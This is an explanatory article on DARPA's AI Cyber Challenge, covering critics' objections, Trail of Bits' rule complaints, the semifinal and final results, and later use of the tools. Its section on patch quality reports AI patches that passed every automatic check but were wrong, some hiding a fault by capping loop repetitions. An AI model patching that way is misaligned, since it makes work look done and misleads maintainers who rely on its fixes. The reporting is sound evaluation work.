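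Some of the praise was about a different problem. Chloe Messdaghi of Protect AI told Security Boulevard that she applauded the administration for recognising that hackers could help close security gaps in AI platforms. Her company had just launched a scheme to pay researchers for finding such gaps. The public test of chatbots at DEF CON fit her description much better than AIxCC did. WeLiveSecurity, the security company ESET's blog, made the same mistake when it described the prizes as money for "solving AI security problems".

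Security vendors responded even more warmly. Of the three quoted in *Industry Experts React to DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2023), only Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, which connects companies with human testers, added a warning. He said that AI would "supercharge adversaries" as well as defenders and that human testers would still be necessary.

The launch drew few named critics, and the sharpest doubts came from readers commenting under Schneier's post. One, signing as RobertT, called the $4 million top prize "cute" and asked whether the technology would be worth more to an attacker or a defender. Another, Clive Robinson, disputed the premise that infrastructure runs mostly on open-source code, arguing that the software inside network cards and other devices is nearly all proprietary. Robinson had a point about devices. Taesoo Kim, a Georgia Tech professor on Team Atlanta, said on OpenSSF's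 podcast *What’s in the SOSS?* that hospitals and some government bodies wanted to analyse their systems but had no access to the source code. His team was building a way to analyse the finished program instead.

More scepticism became known after the contest, some of it from competitors. Kim said that Team Atlanta had been "extremely skeptical" at the start. The team had tested every language-model service then available, found them all unusable and decided to do without them.

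### Trail of Bits' objections

The most detailed criticism came in January 2024 from Trail of Bits, a company that intended to win the contest. It thought the contest would significantly advance the field, but it sent DARPA four objections to the draft rules. The company had an interest in how DARPA responded. Its system, Buttercup, eventually used language models only where older tools fell short, so rules that made memorised answers worthless would hurt it less than some rivals. Its own tests also supported its caution, since they found that models matched experts only at tasks that were mainly about handling language, such as writing phishing emails (Trail of Bits, 2024).

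Its first objection was that models had probably memorised old, published flaws, and it predicted that systems which scored well on such flaws would struggle outside the contest. DARPA responded in its final rules for the semifinal, the *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), by basing less than a third of the planted flaws on existing ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers wrote most of the flaws for the 2025 final by hand, though they took inspiration from old ones.

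Zhang and colleagues also gave a simple patching program all 63 planted flaws from the final, with inputs that triggered them. It repaired 31 correctly. The program used a Claude model whose training data ended in October 2024, before the organisers had made the challenges, so the model can't have memorised the answers, though it may have seen the older flaws that inspired some of the planted ones.

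Kim's team had tried something similar around the time of the semifinal, replacing the names in a piece of code with meaningless words. Earlier models could not reason about code altered this way, but the newer ones could, even when the team had written the code specially for the test. Because of this result, the team changed its mind about language models and rebuilt much of its system around them. The first objection was therefore sound when Trail of Bits made it, but the prediction failed, since the finalists' systems went on to find real flaws in software outside the contest.

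Trail of Bits also objected that competitors would know the projects in advance and build systems that worked on little else. It wanted at least 65% of the challenges to come from projects kept secret until each stage. DARPA named two of the five semifinal projects beforehand, Linux and the automation server Jenkins, so at most three were secret. It disclosed none of the projects before the final.

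That answered the objection as written, but teams could still prepare, and the finalists specialised in the format of the challenges more than in particular projects. All the scored projects in the final used OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, and five of the seven finalists arrived with test inputs they had collected from public sources such as OSS-Fuzz and GitHub. Systems also came to depend on the standard OSS-Fuzz packaging. Zhang and colleagues found that when a project departed from it, the difference could stop a system from starting properly.

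The third objection was that a system could lose points for mislabelling a flaw. Trail of Bits feared this because one memory error can fit several closely related entries in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. The final largely avoided the problem by counting any flaw that let an input crash the program through the test harness. Some systems still failed to tell similar flaws apart. When the organisers planted five overflows in one function of shadowsocks-libev, a networking tool, these systems treated them as a single flaw because they differed only by line number.

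Finally, Trail of Bits pointed out that the scoring ignored how much a patch slowed the program down, so a team could submit a correct patch that no maintainer would accept. DARPA seems not to have addressed this objection. For the semifinal, it changed the patch score only by dropping the small bonus for tidy code. The scoring of the final, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, gave more points for patches submitted sooner but did not measure how fast the repaired program ran.

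Many patches were wrong even though they passed every automatic check. Zhang and colleagues had experts read such patches from the simple patching program and from Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and the experts judged 46% of the simple program's and 38% of Claude Code's to be wrong. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Others stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions, which hid the fault that caused it. The two top teams did better, but 16% and 21% of their patches were still wrong. Atkinson's doubt about validity was justified for patches, much more than for the discoveries, which a machine could confirm by running the program.

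### The results

The semifinal took place in August 2024. DARPA received nearly 40 systems and ran each on the same five projects: Linux, Jenkins, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. Together, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. Team Atlanta's system also found a real bug in SQLite3, which SQLite's developers then fixed.

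Carney, by then the programme manager, said the semifinal showed that AI systems could find and patch vulnerabilities. The semifinal was weaker evidence for language models in particular. Kim recalled that Team Atlanta had reached the final by finding many of its bugs with traditional tools. Getting a real discovery out of a language model also didn't require a $2 million prize. Ortega (2024), replying to news of the semifinal on a security mailing list, said that almost six months earlier he had used a language model with a simple tool of his own to find a memory error in the operating system OpenBSD.

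The scored round of the final began on 26 June 2025, and the seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Of the 48 scored challenges, 16 required a system to search a whole project and 32 required it to examine a recent change to the code. A system earned up to two points for proving a flaw and up to six for patching it, and both awards shrank towards half their value as the deadline approached. Systems could earn more by judging whether another tool's warnings were correct and by matching each proof to its patch, but they lost points for wrong matches.

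| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 (first announced as 70) |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%, first announced as 77%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%, first announced as 61%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Press reports give lower percentages for the final because the organisers first miscounted the planted flaws. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, gave the total as 70, and CyberScoop and Cybersecurity Dive reported the resulting figures of 77% found and 61% patched. DARPA later corrected the total to 63. The numbers found and patched did not change, so both percentages rose. DARPA's corrected release still wrongly describes 68% as the share of identified flaws that the teams patched, when it is the share of all planted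 flaws.

Results improved greatly between the semifinal and the final, but the two rounds had different budgets and scoring rules. Teams could spend $1,000 or more on each challenge in the final, compared with $100 in the semifinal. In the semifinal, a system could score for a patch only if that same system had also proved the flaw existed, which held back systems that were better at fixing flaws than finding them. The totals also combine every team's work, so they overstate what running a single system would achieve.

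Counts of the real flaws vary by source and date. DARPA reported 18 in August 2025, with patches for 11, all in Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reported 27 candidates, all of which engineers reproduced, though some were not security problems. The documentation for Apache POI, a library for reading Office files, warns that processing a document may cause any kind of error, so a file that merely causes one doesn't count as a vulnerability. The developers of other projects had fixed some of the bugs before anyone reported them.

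DARPA's figure of about $152 per task needs similar care. Carney's slides define it as the cost per success, which could be a proof, a patch, a correct judgment of a warning or a matched set of these. The seven teams together spent $359,000 on computing and models during the scored round, or about $5,000 for each of the 54 planted and 18 real flaws they found. A single team's cost per flaw could be much lower, because several teams often paid to find the same one. Neither figure includes the two years of work spent building the systems.

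### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, Trail of Bits 219.4 and Theori 210.7. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom were on the winning team, attribute most of the gap to the fact that Team Atlanta's system kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on and then almost stopped scoring, probably because of Wireshark, a network analysis program whose 47 test harnesses took up about a terabyte of disk space once built. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory on the machine that coordinated the others and never recovered. Team Atlanta's system also failed, without any warning, on every challenge based on Apache POI.

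Trail of Bits finished second, ahead of Theori, because its submissions were more accurate. Theori had more points before the penalty for wrong submissions, but fewer than a third of its patches were correct. The penalty took 16.3 points off its score, and it finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, with a prize $1.5 million smaller.

To find out what language models had added, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the planted flaws under good laboratory conditions. It found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Six of the seven competing systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Most were in the challenges about recent code changes, where a model could examine the new code for likely flaws.

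Fuzzing does badly when a program checks or transforms its input before reaching the faulty code. If the program first has to decompress a file, for example, almost any random change makes the file unreadable, and the program rejects it. A language model can read the code, recognise the compression and write a short script that produces a valid file containing the dangerous input. Five teams passed such files to their fuzzers, including files that had failed to trigger a fault, because a file that comes close is a much better starting point for random changes than a blank one. Three teams' systems also gave the model data on which parts of the code the fuzzers had reached.

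Kim also gave the example of Nginx, which compares some pieces of text by first converting them into numbers with a hash function. The function is practically impossible to run backwards, so symbolic execution, a method that works out mathematically which inputs lead to which part of a program, cannot get past it. A model can recognise the hash function and suggest replacing it with something simpler for the analysis.

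The language models also had limits. Fuzzing and all the competing systems missed two flaws in the data-transfer tool curl. These flaws lay behind several steps of encryption or scrambling, where a model's small errors add up. Nobody has rerun the finalists' systems without the language models, so the evidence for the models' contribution comes from comparison with ordinary fuzzing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied ordinary fuzzing and a basic patching agent would have finished in the top three. The final therefore rewarded good engineering at least as much as clever AI.

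### In use by 2026

The released systems are in use, mainly by the people who built them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000 of the $1.4 million that DARPA and ARPA-H had set aside for such work. OpenSSF now hosts two of the resulting tools. One, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36, according to Woeste. Samsung, whose researchers were on the winning team, began using Team Atlanta's system on its own software soon after the final. Outsiders have found the systems harder to use because the competition versions were designed for a large cloud budget. Kim said that even his lab could not afford to run its system that way, and the team began making a version for a single computer.

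General-purpose models have meanwhile taken on much of the same work. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its new Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Two people at firms with rival tools commented to Cybersecurity Dive. Nighswander of Theori said "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now", and Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits warned that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on such a model without noticing. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Justin Cappos, who helped design the AIxCC format, said in NYU's *Claude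 Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* that AI tools had done better than expected, but he called many AI-generated bug reports "a lot of junk". Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to make systems like the finalists' simpler, but they would keep the fuzzers and other conventional tools because a model working alone can still report a flaw that isn't there.
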